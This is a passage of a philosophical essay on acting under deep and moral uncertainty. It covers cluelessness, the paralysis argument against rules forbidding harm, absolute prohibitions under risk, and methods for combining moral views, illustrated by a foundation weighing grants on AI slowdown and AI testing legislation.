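Saving money and sharing research with only a few people have a low footprint, and he agrees that they could help successors find something better to do. He still sees ways they could go wrong. Other donors might copy someone who saves and miss an urgent opportunity. Someone who studies possible interventions might become attached to one and attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. Successors can't repair damage that becomes irreversible before they act, and they may not share the donor's values.

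These worries strike many people as far-fetched. A participant in the EA Forum discussion in August argued that learning helps with almost any goal, and saw no reason why helping everyone impartially should be an exception. The participant admitted, though, that when people have imprecise beliefs, learning can widen the range of probabilities they give to a claim, an effect philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose someone has flipped a fair coin out of your sight. You give heads a probability of exactly 0.5, and some unrelated claim a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A reliable friend then tells you that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads now also runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so you have learned something true and become less certain about the coin. It would be strange if most research worked like this, and the participant didn't think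 it does.

Another participant compared two options: killing the hundred people most likely to reduce our uncertainty about which actions are better, or giving them $10 million that someone would otherwise spend on torture. DiGiovanni agrees that we should obviously choose the grant when all of our reasons count. He doesn't agree that impartial concern for total consequences favors it, because both options would have countless side effects that nobody can weigh. Many readers will take this as evidence that one of his premises is false, as Chappell does with nuclear war. But rejecting his conclusion about the killings doesn't show that a research grant is better than leaving the money in the bank, because the difference between those options is much less extreme.

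DiGiovanni allows an exception for someone trapped in a box, where the effects of an action would stay inside. He thinks comparing actions impartially would be possible there, but says he can't think of a real case that resembles it. Quietly saving money or reading alone at home comes closer than the other strategies, but the savings and ideas are useful only if someone eventually uses them to affect the outside world.

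## Whether a rule against doing harm forbids every intervention

A donor who can't tell whether a campaign would make the world better overall might hope to decide by moral rules instead. Most people think morality includes a rule against harming people, even for a good cause. If the campaign breaks no moral rule, perhaps she may fund it without knowing its total effect. But *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that unknown long-run effects cause even more trouble for people who accept a rule against harm than for people who judge acts only by their consequences.

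### Doing harm and allowing it

The philosopher Philippa Foot described a driver hurrying to rescue five people from a rising tide. The only path that will get him there in time is narrow, and a person walking on it can't get out of his way. Most people think he has to stop, even though the five will drown. According to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, he has to stop because reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm.

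The philosopher Shelly Kagan noticed that the doctrine doesn't fully explain the case, because the man would also actively save five people by driving on. A full explanation also requires what MacAskill and Mogensen call the *harm-benefit asymmetry*, the idea that reasons against harming someone are stronger than reasons to benefit someone by the same amount. Suppose, for illustration, that a death you cause counts six times as much as a death you allow or a life you save. Driving on then scores 5 − 6 = −1 compared with stopping. Driving on is worse than stopping for any weight above five.

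MacAskill and Mogensen give no extra weight to benefits you produce yourself, even if harms you cause yourself count for more. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug, and you can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. They reject the extra weight because they think you clearly ought to hand the vial over, whereas if lives you save yourself counted six times as much as lives you let others save, you should keep it.

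When the outcome is uncertain, they follow the philosopher Seth Lazar and calculate an expected value in which any killing or broken promise counts against an outcome. They imagine a sealed box of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for shaking it, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. If the two are equally likely, and saving a life counts as 1 and killing someone as −6, shaking the box scores ½ × 1 − ½ × 6 = −2.5, and a dollar doesn't make up for that. They argue that anyone who refuses to shake the box should also refuse to drive to the supermarket.

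### The paralysis argument

Their argument has five premises:

1. Almost anything you do helps determine who will be born, and so leads in time to many deaths and many rescues that nobody can foresee.
2. If you act, you do the harms that follow in this way. If you stay still, you only allow the harms that occur.
3. You have no more reason to expect unforeseeable harms, or unforeseeable benefits, from acting than from staying still.
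4. Doing harm counts for more than allowing harm or producing benefits, and benefits you produce count no more than benefits you allow.
5. The unforeseeable effects matter far more than the foreseeable ones.

They conclude that you should do as little as possible.

The first premise relies on the same facts as Greaves's story about the old lady. A single drive to buy milk carries a significant risk of changing who is conceived that day. In the United States, the average motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. So if your trip eventually replaces a hundred future motorists with a different hundred, it brings about roughly one fatal accident and prevents roughly one.

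Suppose that 100 unforeseeable deaths and 100 unforeseeable rescues will follow whether you drive or stay at home. Then:

> Driving: 100 − 6 × 100 = −500
>
> Staying still: 100 − 100 = 0

The benefits of a shopping trip can't outweigh 500 lives. Saving a child doesn't help either, because you would then be responsible for everything she and all her descendants go on to do. The vial case matters here too, because if benefits you produced also counted six times as much, driving would score 600 − 600 = 0, and the trip would be permitted.

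Under the argument, a person sealed off from the world could do as much as she liked, like DiGiovanni's person trapped in a box. But she would first have to buy a bomb shelter, drive to it and fill it with food, which the argument also rules out. MacAskill and Mogensen think the argument's conclusion is absurd, and that people who accept the usual rules about harm therefore have to change their views.

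### Why staying still counts as allowing

Staying still can be a way of doing harm. Suppose an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you just lie there, you seem to kill her. According to Jonathan Bennett, the philosopher who devised this case, you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about your behavior that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Staying still rules out nearly all of them, so on his theory you make her death happen.

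If Bennett is right, you make the future happen by staying at home just as you do by driving, because the exact future that follows depends on your sitting there. All your options then involve doing harm, and premise 2 is false.

MacAskill and Mogensen answer that a whole future can depend on your staying still even if no single event in it does. Suppose that three events, such as deaths, will all occur if you stay still. Each of your other options would lead to exactly two of them, and each pair is equally common. Each event would still occur under two thirds of the alternatives, so none of them depends on your staying still, but the combination does. You might therefore make the combination happen while only allowing each death in it. They admit that this idea is hard to grasp.

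They also doubt Bennett's theory. In another well-known case, Henry is in a sealed room, and if he stays still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. On Bennett's theory, Henry kills Bill if he lies there daydreaming, but most people would say he lets Bill die. In the philosopher Warren Quinn's version, Henry is also holding a net that will save five falling people if he keeps it in place. It seems Henry may stay still, although people normally may not kill one person to save five.

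MacAskill and Mogensen can't say exactly why the earthquake case is different, and they aren't certain that their argument supports immobility. If it doesn't, they expect it to require something nearly as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never planning anything. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, defends the rule against doing harm but accepts premise 2 for the sake of argument. She doubts that rejecting the premise would help, because people who can't avoid doing harm should presumably do as little as they can, and trying to do so could take over their lives.

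### Harms nobody foresees or intends

The simplest reply to the argument, from Lenman, is that people may ignore effects they couldn't have foreseen. But it is hard to say which effects those are. If an effect is foreseeable only when you can know that it will occur, the rule permits reckless driving. If it is foreseeable whenever its probability is above some cutoff, the cutoff has to depend on the size of the harm. Suppose you are about to press a button that has a chance just below the cutoff of killing one person. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead, you should obviously reconsider. MacAskill and Mogensen already weight harms by their probability, so they can accept that the size of a harm matters too.

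Someone might say instead that people aren't responsible for harms that other people freely choose to cause. On this view, if your trip to the supermarket leads to the birth of a murderer, you aren't responsible for the murders he commits. Quinn suggested a limit of this kind. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator and knows that a competitor will make the sale if he doesn't. He should refuse, even though the dictator's forces would do the killing and the victims would die either way.

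But the arms dealer knows what the weapons are for. Suppose you cut in front of a driver who, unknown to you, is on his way to rob a bank, and you delay the robbery by five minutes. In a sense you caused the robbery that took place, but you don't seem to have harmed the people in the bank. The arms dealer case shows that other people's choices don't always excuse you, but leaves open whether they excuse you when you have no idea what those people will do.

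On Fiona Woollard's theory, you do harm only if every link between your behavior and the harm meets certain conditions. A causal chain that runs through centuries of traffic and chance meetings probably contains a link that fails to meet them. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of a magician's box that contains millions of hidden mechanisms. When you press a button on top, the mechanisms run and a person in the front row dies. You have killed that person, although nobody knows what happened inside the box, so the complexity of a causal chain isn't enough to show that you did no harm. But the example differs from a drive to the supermarket, because you know before you press the button that it will kill someone who would otherwise have lived, and you know who.

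The *doctrine of double effect* offers another way to resist the argument. It holds that harm people intend, whether as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than harm they foresee as a side effect. Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, reports David O'Brien's suggestion that a rule against harm could cover only intended harm. A shopper knows that somebody may die centuries later because of her trip, but she isn't aiming at the death or using it to get her milk.

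Limiting the rule to intended harm avoids paralysis, but it gives up part of the original rule. The driver in the jeep doesn't intend to kill the walker, so under the limited rule he may drive on, killing one person to save five. Chappell therefore expects most defenders of the rule to want something stronger. He also cites a 2014 paper in which Howard Nye argues against using double effect here by comparing small harms used as a means with much greater harms caused as a side effect.

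Chappell suspects that we object to running over the walker mainly because we can picture him. Nobody can picture a stranger who dies in 2300, so a rule against harming that stranger seems ridiculous. If that is the only difference between the two victims, he thinks it also weakens the case for a special rule about people we can see.

### Unruh's defense of the rule

Unruh doesn't rely on the victims being far away. She agrees that many consequences are too remote to count as things we do, and that we don't blame a thief's grandfather for the theft. But a shopper can foresee that her trip will lead to some deaths, even if she can't foresee whose. The rule should count against pouring a chemical into a well, even if the person pouring it knows only that it will eventually turn poisonous. People may impose small risks, as they do whenever they use a gas oven, but the shopper's trip is almost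 certain to lead eventually to somebody's death.

Her own answer depends on each person's risk of harm before the outcome is known. She describes a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge that is very likely to fall on the cars below. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If Ann's rock hits someone, that person might have been safe if she had left the old one there. But Ann hasn't raised any driver's risk, so what she did is much less bad than putting a rock on an empty rail.

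Unruh thinks driving to the supermarket is like replacing the rock. The trip is as likely to prevent any given future person's early death as to cause it, so it raises nobody's risk. The reason against it is therefore too weak to forbid everyday actions.

MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar reply and rejected it because of a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance whose computer will disable the brakes and run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients on board. Everyone in the town is more likely to survive if it buys the ambulance, but buying it still seems wrong.

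Unruh answers that the rule applies to each kind of harm separately. The ambulance raises everyone's risk of being run over, and a better chance of reaching the hospital doesn't cancel that. A company that raises its customers' risk of one cancer harms them even if it lowers their risk of another by the same amount. A drive to the supermarket passes this stricter test too, because nobody can name a kind of distant harm that it makes more likely.

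Unruh supports her view with a case about vaccines. Some vials in a warehouse are contaminated and will cause the disease they are meant to prevent. An officer switches to a second warehouse with the same rate of contamination because it involves less paperwork. Different people will now fall ill, but nobody's risk has changed, and the switch seems permissible. Those who fall ill may still have a claim to compensation. Unruh thinks such claims call for reasonable precautions but don't mean the officer should have done nothing.

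This is the strongest reply to the argument as it applies to shopping, but it depends on the evidence being balanced. Unruh can say that the trip is as likely to prevent a death as to cause one because there is no reason to expect either, which makes it a case of simple cluelessness. A campaign to slow AI doesn't have this symmetry, because the board can name harms that the campaign makes more likely, including some to people who are already alive.

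### Whether the rule also forbids having children

If long-run effects make it wrong to drive to the supermarket, they also seem to make it wrong to have a child. Parents can predict a little about their child's early years, but nothing about what her descendants will do to other people in a thousand years. Most people who accept a rule against harm don't object to having children, so perhaps they give harm less extra weight than the argument requires.

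Defenders of the rule could say that most lives contain far more good than harm. Suppose there are ten benefits for every harm. If harms count six times as much, the total is still 10 − 6 = +4, so bringing about such a life is permissible. But this doesn't help the shopper, because the argument compares driving with staying home. If she stays home, she can expect the same ten benefits and one harm, but she only allows the harm, so it gets no extra weight and her total is 10 − 1 = +9. Staying home scores higher however good life is, as long as it is equally good either way.

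A parent's case is a little different, because without her decision the child would not exist to enjoy anything. The objection about procreation is therefore less useful than it seems for finding the mistake in the argument. MacAskill and Mogensen could also welcome the objection, because they are trying to show that the usual rules lead to absurd results.

### Acting for posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen see one promising way to avoid the argument's conclusion. The argument forbids what the shopper does because a carton of milk is too small a benefit to justify centuries of harm. Someone who works to prevent human extinction can weigh a long-run benefit against the harm, so the argument doesn't forbid her work. But this exception covers only work for the long-run future. Everything else would still be forbidden, so people would have to devote their whole lives to posterity.

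They don't consider this a fatal objection. Impartial consequentialism makes much the same demand, so people who accept rules and people who judge by consequences end up living the same way. The main drawback is that defenders of rules can no longer complain that consequentialism asks too much. Unruh accepts only limited duties to make the future safer, because she thinks the rule against doing harm never forbade ordinary life.

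A rule against doing harm may forbid efforts to prevent human extinction, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long and terrible one more likely. If harms count six times as much as benefits, and the good and terrible futures are equally large, extending the future is permissible only if the chance that it will be terrible is less than one in seven, or about 14%. If the terrible future would contain ten times as much suffering as the good one contains happiness, the limit is one in 61, or about 1.6%. So the rule can permit preventing extinction, but only with a good deal of confidence that the future won't be terrible.

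To escape paralysis, a donor needs reason to think that her work benefits the long-run future. If Mogensen's separate argument for cluelessness is right, she has no such reason for any project she could fund. This conclusion comes from combining the two arguments, which MacAskill and Mogensen don't do. Unruh comes closest when she observes that any attempt to compensate future people for an act would carry the same unknown risks as the act itself.

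The foundation's campaign, which either gains or loses 100, is an example. Without a rule against harm, it was incomparable with doing nothing for the donor whose probability *q* that it helps runs from 0.4 to 0.7. If harm that the campaign causes counts six times as much as the good it does, its expected value becomes:

> 100*q* − 600(1 − *q*) = 700*q* − 600

This is −320 when *q* is 0.4 and −110 when *q* is 0.7. The campaign is now worse than doing nothing under every function in her representor. To approve it, she would have to be about 86% sure that it helps. Even if harm counted only two and a half times as much as benefit, the whole range would still be below zero.

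### Absolute prohibitions under risk

So far, harm has had extra weight, but enough good could outweigh it. Some philosophers have defended rules that no amount of good can outweigh. Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, and Robert Nozick seems to have thought the same about violating someone's rights against coercion. Such a rule is easy to apply when you know whether an act breaks it, and Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what to do when you are unsure.

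In one example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and you can't tell whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, he may have lost his protection against being shot, but if he isn't, you would be killing an innocent man.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers what happens if any chance of a violation is enough to forbid an act. Nearly every act has some chance of breaking a rule. Anything you do this afternoon, even staying in bed, might break a promise you have forgotten. This is worse than the conclusion of the paralysis argument, which permits staying still. But if an act is forbidden only when a violation is certain, the rule almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

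A natural compromise is to forbid an act only if the chance of a violation is above some threshold. Huemer objects that two acts can each be below the threshold while the pair is above it. Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent is less than 25%, and two skiers on different slopes each have a 20% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but if their chances are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one of them is innocent, so you seemingly may not shoot both. Courts have the same problem. If judges convict only when they are 99% sure, about 100 of every 10,000 people they punish will be innocent.

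Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the rule protects individual people. Each skier has a claim not to be shot, and the pair has no further claim. If the chance is low enough for each, the higher combined chance doesn't matter. This fits the reason many people give for such rules, that nobody should be sacrificed for a total.

People also object that any threshold is arbitrary, since it is hard to believe that going to a football game is fine at a 27% chance of breaking a promise but wrong at 28%. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold instead of choosing one. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house today. Seeing the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. If you did promise, painting fulfills an absolute duty, which is better than any pleasure, and going to the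 game violates that duty, which is worse than any loss.

Let *p* be the probability that you promised. For each level of value, compare your chances of doing at least that well:

| | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an absolute duty | *p* | 0 |
| At least 20 | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| At least 5 | 1 | 1 − *p* |

Painting is at least as good in every row exactly when *p* is 0.5 or more. You then have no reason to go to the game, because painting gives you at least as good a chance of reaching any level. Below 0.5, this comparison doesn't rule out going. Tarsney therefore derives a threshold of one half from the structure of the duty, at least in simple cases. This threshold is lenient, because someone who follows it may do things that have a 49% chance of breaking a rule she considers absolute.

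Another solution is to ignore a chance of violating the rule if it is small enough. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that this lets absolute rules give usable guidance under risk. This solution is much stricter than Tarsney's threshold, because it excuses only remote chances of a violation. But it has the same problem as Lenman's cutoff, since a chance small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large to ignore when a million are.

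Small chances also add up. If a donor makes 100 grants, each with an independent 1% chance of violating somebody's rights, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. A donor who ignores 1% chances can approve each grant but may have trouble defending the whole program, unless she accepts the reply about individuals.

An absolute rule against *intending* harm might avoid some of these problems, because people usually know what they intend. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but he knows that he isn't trying to kill them. Jackson and Smith, however, doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions. Huemer allows that the rule could cover only conscious intentions, but this doesn't help with the skier, whom you would shoot deliberately without knowing whether he is innocent.

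### What the rules imply for a campaign to slow AI

The foundation's board could apply any of these rules to its campaign. Suppose the campaign seeks a law that would stop companies from training the most powerful systems for two years. The member who dislikes telling people what they may build gives a 30% probability to the view that such a law would violate developers' rights, and she thinks asking for it is as bad as imposing it.

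| Rule | Verdict on the campaign |
|---|---|
| Harm counts six times as much as benefit | Forbids it |
| Unruh's rule against raising anyone's risk of a particular harm | Counts against it if delaying medicines is doing harm |
| A rule that excludes harms other people choose to cause | Permits it |
| Absolute rule against violating rights, with no tolerance for risk | Forbids it |
| The same absolute rule, ignoring only tiny chances | Forbids it |
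| The same absolute rule, with a threshold of one half | Permits it |
| Double effect | Doesn't forbid it, but can't show that it is justified |

The second verdict depends on the patients who may die waiting for medicines. The board would be stopping other people from producing those medicines, which looks more like doing harm than allowing it. On Unruh's view, making the same patients safer from an AI takeover doesn't cancel this harm, because a takeover is a different kind of harm. A large enough benefit could still justify the campaign, but the board doesn't know whether the campaign would produce one.

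Assessing the risk to each person separately does more to justify the shopper's trip than the board's campaign. The trip may lead to someone's death, but the chance that any particular person will be the victim is tiny. If the campaign backfires and raises the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it raises each person's risk of being killed by the same amount.

The rule that excludes other people's choices is the most lenient toward the board, because the campaign can do little harm except through legislators and companies. Anyone who agrees about the arms dealer will find it too lenient. Critics have already warned the board that reckless companies may use the slowdown to catch up, so the board can't claim it had no idea what they would do.

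The absolute rule's verdict depends on its risk threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the board may fund this campaign, which has a 30% chance of violating someone's rights. If it also funds a second campaign with an independent 30% chance of violating someone else's rights, the chance of at least one violation is 51%. The board may therefore fund either campaign but not both, unless it assesses the risk to each group of developers separately.

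Double effect barely helps the board decide. Nobody on the board intends for patients to die or for a reckless company to take the lead, so the campaign doesn't break the rule against intended harm. But under double effect, an act can still be wrong if its foreseen harms outweigh its benefits, so the board has to compare the campaign's total harms with its total benefits, which it was unable to do before.

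## What the test returns when moral views are combined

Different moral rules led to seven different verdicts on the foundation's campaign to slow AI. The robustness test requires one verdict that holds across every view that deserves weight, so the foundation's board needs a way to combine those views. The effect of combining them is easier to see with a milder proposal. Suppose someone asks the board to fund lobbying for a law that would require companies to let outside experts test new AI systems before release.

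One board member judges the law by its effects over the next few years. She expects fewer scams and less bad medical advice, so she approves. Another member is an impartial consequentialist who accepts DiGiovanni's argument. He expects the law to influence which companies and countries lead in AI, and he can't tell whether the effects over centuries would be good or bad on balance. He holds a *clueless view*, a combination of moral theory, principles of belief and decision rule that makes most real options incomparable. A third member follows a rule against doing harm. The law might delay a system that would have caught some patients' cancers early. She objects if she thinks the board would be harming those patients, but not if she thinks it would only be allowing harm.

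A donor who finds all three views partly convincing has to combine them too.

### Three readings of the test

People who look for a robustly good intervention may have any of these standards in mind:

- **Unanimity:** the intervention is better than doing nothing on every view.
- **No objection:** it is better on at least one view and worse on none.
- **Average:** its value is positive after the donor weights each view by how plausible she finds it.

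Unanimity is the robustness test itself, and the other two are looser versions. They treat the testing law differently:

| Reading | The harm-avoiding member has no objection | The harm-avoiding member objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails |
| No objection | Passes | Fails |
| Average | No sign, unless the clueless view has almost no weight | No sign, unless the clueless view has almost no weight |

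The harm-avoiding member can change the result only under the no-objection reading. Under the other two readings, the clueless member usually determines the result, even though he has no preference about the law.

### Why unanimity passes nothing

The law's failure under unanimity has nothing to do with its details. If any view that counts is silent on every option, no option can pass. Let *c* be the silent view, A any option and N doing nothing. Since *c* doesn't rank A above N, there is at least one probability function *p* for which:

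> EV(A, *c*, *p*) ≤ EV(N, *c*, *p*)

But A passes only if EV(A, *m*, *p*) > EV(N, *m*, *p*) for every view *m* and every function *p*. That inequality doesn't hold when *m* is *c*, so A fails the test. Since A could have been any option, every option fails.

The proof doesn't depend on how much weight each view gets, so a donor who is 90% convinced of the clueless view gets the same empty result as one who is 2% convinced, as long as 2% is enough for the view to count. Searching harder will help them only if they find an intervention that the clueless view ranks above doing nothing. Stopping the launch of a system that would almost certainly seize power might be one. The proof doesn't support opponents of the testing law, because lobbying against the law fails for the same reason.

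The board could leave silent views out of the count, an approach known as bracketing, but it would then be using a weaker test.

### Treating silence as an abstention

Under the no-objection reading, a silent view can't block anything. The philosopher Jacob Ross used similar reasoning to argue that people can ignore moral nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. Suppose you are 99% sure of nihilism and 1% sure of an ordinary moral theory, and you have to send a runaway trolley left or right. The ordinary theory favors left and nihilism provides no reason to go right, so you should go left.

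In 2013 William MacAskill turned this into a general principle in order to criticize it. According to Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, the principle is that you should choose *x* over *y* if some theories you find credible favor *x* and none favors *y*. It applies the no-objection reading to any pair of options, so the theories with a preference decide when the others have none.

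MacAskill's objection is that this kind of tie-breaking can go in a circle. Suppose the board can fund the testing law, fund a program that trains safety researchers, or do nothing and leave the money in the bank, and that three views count:

| View | Preference | Silent on |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today matter, and nobody can compare their welfare with that of people not yet born | The law over the training program | The bank, because the savings would go to people not yet born |
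| Future people matter most, and researchers are more useful if they start early | The training program over the bank | The law, because its long-run effects are unclear |
| Nobody should restrict what others may build | The bank over the law | The training program, because its graduates might or might not write restrictions |

For each pair of options, only one of the three views ranks one option above the other. Tie-breaking therefore ranks the law above the training program, the training program above the bank, and the bank above the law. The training program passes the no-objection test because it beats doing nothing, but the law fails the test despite ranking above the training program.

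He also objects that tie-breaking can give too much power to an unlikely view with little at stake. Suppose the donor is 99% confident in a view on which the bank is better than the law by 100, and which doesn't compare the training program with either. She gives the remaining 1% to a view that ranks the law first, the training program second and the bank last, with a difference of 1 between the law and the bank. Only the unlikely view compares the training program with the other two, so tie-breaking puts the law above the training program and the training program above the bank. To avoid a circular ranking, she then has to put the law above the bank. But a direct comparison favors the bank by 0.99 × 100 to 0.01 × 1, or 99 to 0.01.

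MacAskill's replacement applies only when every view without a preference ranks the two options as exactly equal. This avoids circles but no longer lets anyone ignore nihilism, since nihilists deny that options are equally good. Tarsney proposes a repair using John Broome's definition of equality, under which *x* and *y* are equal if neither is better than the other, anything better than *y* is also better than *x*, and *y* is better than anything *x* is better than. For a nihilist, nothing is better than anything, so any two options meet the definition. Ordinary incomparable options don't meet it, so the repaired principle avoids MacAskill's circle.

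The clueless view fails this definition too, although in practice it can look a lot like nihilism. Doing nothing and gaining a dollar is better than doing nothing under every probability function, but it isn't better than the testing law, so doing nothing and the law aren't equal in Broome's sense. Tarsney's repair therefore lets the board ignore a member who thinks nothing matters, but not one who thinks the future matters enormously and can't tell how the law would affect it.

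### Averaging the views

A donor who wants the stakes on each moral view to matter could take an average across views. To *maximize expected choiceworthiness*, she multiplies the value an option has on each view by her confidence in that view, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. This is an expected value calculation with uncertainty about morality in place of uncertainty about the facts. It also needs a common scale, so that 10 units on one view mean as much as 10 on another.

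Suppose for now that there is no cluelessness, so the law has a definite value on each moral view. It is worth +10 on the near-term view, in which the donor has 75% confidence, and −20 on the harm-avoiding view, in which she has 25%. The weighted average is 7.5 − 5 = +2.5, so the law passes despite its negative value on the harm-avoiding view. If the harm were twice as bad, the average would be −2.5 and the law would fail.

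A view on which some acts are infinitely wrong can dominate this calculation. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99, and 1% sure of a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means minus infinity, the average for lying is minus infinity, however unlikely the absolutist theory is. Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong. Both options then average minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them.

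They reply that infinite values cause the same problem when we are uncertain about facts, such as whether churchgoers enter an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. They also suggest that absolutist theories may only rank options, without any fact about how much worse one is than another. A donor could then combine such theories by a voting method that gives an option points for each alternative it beats. If the harm-avoiding member's rule is absolute, the board needs one of these answers before it can average anything.

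### Infectious incomparability

A clueless view causes trouble for the average even when all its values are finite. Suppose the donor splits her confidence between the near-term view, on which the law is worth +10, and the clueless view, on which its value runs from −1,000 to +1,200 depending on the probability function. If the clueless view has weight *w*, then the average runs:

> from 10(1 − *w*) − 1,000*w* to 10(1 − *w*) + 1,200*w*

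The lower end is 10 − 1,010*w*, which is positive only if *w* is less than 10/1,010, or about 1%.

| Weight of the clueless view | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +4.95 | +15.95 |
| 1% | −0.1 | +21.9 |
| 10% | −91 | +129 |
| 50% | −495 | +605 |

MacAskill calls this *infectious incomparability*, because incomparability between two options on one view spreads to the overall verdict. Someone who holds the clueless view thinks there is no good reason to treat any point in its range as the right estimate. That includes the midpoint, +100, which would lead a donor to approve the law easily.

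The 1% limit on the clueless view's weight depends on what is at stake on each view. If the law were worth +100 on the near-term view, the limit would be about 9%. If the clueless view's worst case were −1,000,000, it would be about 0.001%. Adding the harm-avoiding view, which values the law at −20, also lowers the limit. If the near-term view is still three times as likely as the harm-avoiding view, the two average only +2.5, and the limit falls to about 0.25%. A donor who has read DiGiovanni's argument and found it respectable will probably give the clueless view more weight than that. She could still reject the common scale, as in the best-developed remedy.

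### Giving every view the same spread

*Moral Uncertainty* distinguishes between mild and radical incomparability. In a mild case, a career as an excellent clarinetist may be incomparable with one as an excellent philosopher, but a career as an outstanding clarinetist is still better than one as a mediocre philosopher. In a radical case, no amount of one value can make up for a loss of another, so the options in almost any real choice are incomparable.

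The book fills in the gaps in a theory's ranking so that the theory can be averaged with others. A *coherent completion* assigns a number to every option while preserving all the rankings the theory does make. One option is better overall only if it has a higher average on every completion. This works well for mild incomparability because it leaves only a few pairs of options unranked.

Radical incomparability leaves so many gaps in a moral view that its completions can assign almost any numbers. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 0.01% to a view on which nobody can compare different people's well-being. She can save a hundred lives, worth 1,000,000 on utilitarianism, or cure a different person's headache, worth 1. One completion of the unlikely view assigns a trillion to the headache and 1 to the lives. Weighted by 0.01%, the trillion becomes a hundred million,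 which far exceeds the million at stake on utilitarianism. So she supposedly has no reason to prefer saving the lives.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that this completion's value of a trillion is unjustified. If a theory can't compare people with each other, there is little reason to think it shares a scale with utilitarianism. They rescale the theories so that each one's values have the same variance, or spread, across the available options. Suppose doing nothing is a third option, worth 0. After rescaling, utilitarianism assigns 1 to the lives and almost 0 to the headache. The completion that differs most from it assigns 1 to the headache and just above 0 to the lives. The difference in value between the lives and the headache is now the same size in both theories but in opposite directions, so the theory with 99.99% of the weight determines the choice.

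If the board treats the testing law this way and compares it only with doing nothing, the law is one unit better on the near-term view and at most one unit worse on any completion of the clueless view. The average is then at least (1 − *w*) − *w*, which is positive whenever the clueless view has less than half the weight. Raising the limit from 1% to 50% helps donors who take cluelessness seriously, but not those who think it is probably right.

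The rescaling also discards information about stakes. Tarsney raised a related objection, which the book reports in a note. Suppose one theory values only pleasure, while another values pleasure and beauty but gives no way to compare them. The two theories seem to agree about pleasure, so it is odd to put them on unrelated scales. The book questions whether this is a mistake, but suggests that a donor who finds it odd could instead equalize the spread of pleasure and beauty within the second theory.

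Tarsney's objection is more serious for the clueless view than for his own example. The clueless member agrees with other impartial consequentialists about how good each possible future would be, but doesn't assign each future a single probability. An ordinary consequentialist who estimates the law's value at +300 and a clueless one whose estimates range from −1,000 to +1,200 are counting the same lives in the same units. Putting them on separate scales would treat a disagreement about probabilities as a disagreement about value.

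### Counting approvals

The philosopher Lee Elkin avoids common scales by using *approval voting*, which scores each option by the total weight of the moral views that permit it. The clueless view permits both the law and doing nothing, so it adds the same amount to each score.

Suppose the harm-avoiding view forbids the law, and the donor gives 90% of her confidence to the clueless view, 6% to the near-term view and 4% to the harm-avoiding view. The law scores 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96 and doing nothing scores 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94, so the law ranks higher even though she gives most of her confidence to the clueless view. Under the averaging rule, the law would have had no sign.

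But approval voting counts only whether a view permits an option. If the harm-avoiding member came to believe that the delays would kill thousands of patients and lowered her value for the law from −20 to −1,000, the scores would stay at 0.96 and 0.94, while an average of her view and the near-term view would fall from −0.2 to −39.4. In this example the two methods already disagree at −20, because the harm is twice as large as the benefit and nearly as likely to matter.

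This is a serious drawback, because small chances of serious wrongs are a large part of why people care about moral uncertainty. Someone who thinks it is only 40% likely that shrimp matter morally may still decide that a minor pleasure doesn't justify eating them. Under approval voting, she should order the shrimp if the views that make up the other 60% of her confidence favor it.

### Combining grants

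The board may not need to find a single grant that every member likes. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) suggests judging the portfolio as a whole, since one grant can make up for the harm another does. For example, raising the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and vice versa, but raising both prices could reduce consumption of both.

The board could pair the testing law with a fund that speeds up the approval of medical AI. Suppose each grant would be worth these amounts if it received the whole budget:

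| | Near-term view | Harm-avoiding view |
|---|---|---|
| Testing law | +3 | −1 |
| Medical AI fund | −1 | +3 |
| Half the budget to each | +1 | +1 |

At least one member objects to each grant alone, but both approve of the mix. This requires the harm-avoiding member to let a benefit make up for a harm. St Jules notes that some moral theories don't allow this, and under those theories any portfolio containing a forbidden grant is also forbidden.

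In a comment on the essay, Nicolas Macé pointed out that hedging usually isn't needed if the values in different columns can be added. The law's total is already 3 − 1 = +2, and so is the fund's. A mix's total is a weighted average of its parts' totals, so it can't be positive unless at least one part's total is. A portfolio can therefore win over members who refuse to put their views on one scale, but it does little for a donor who averages those views.

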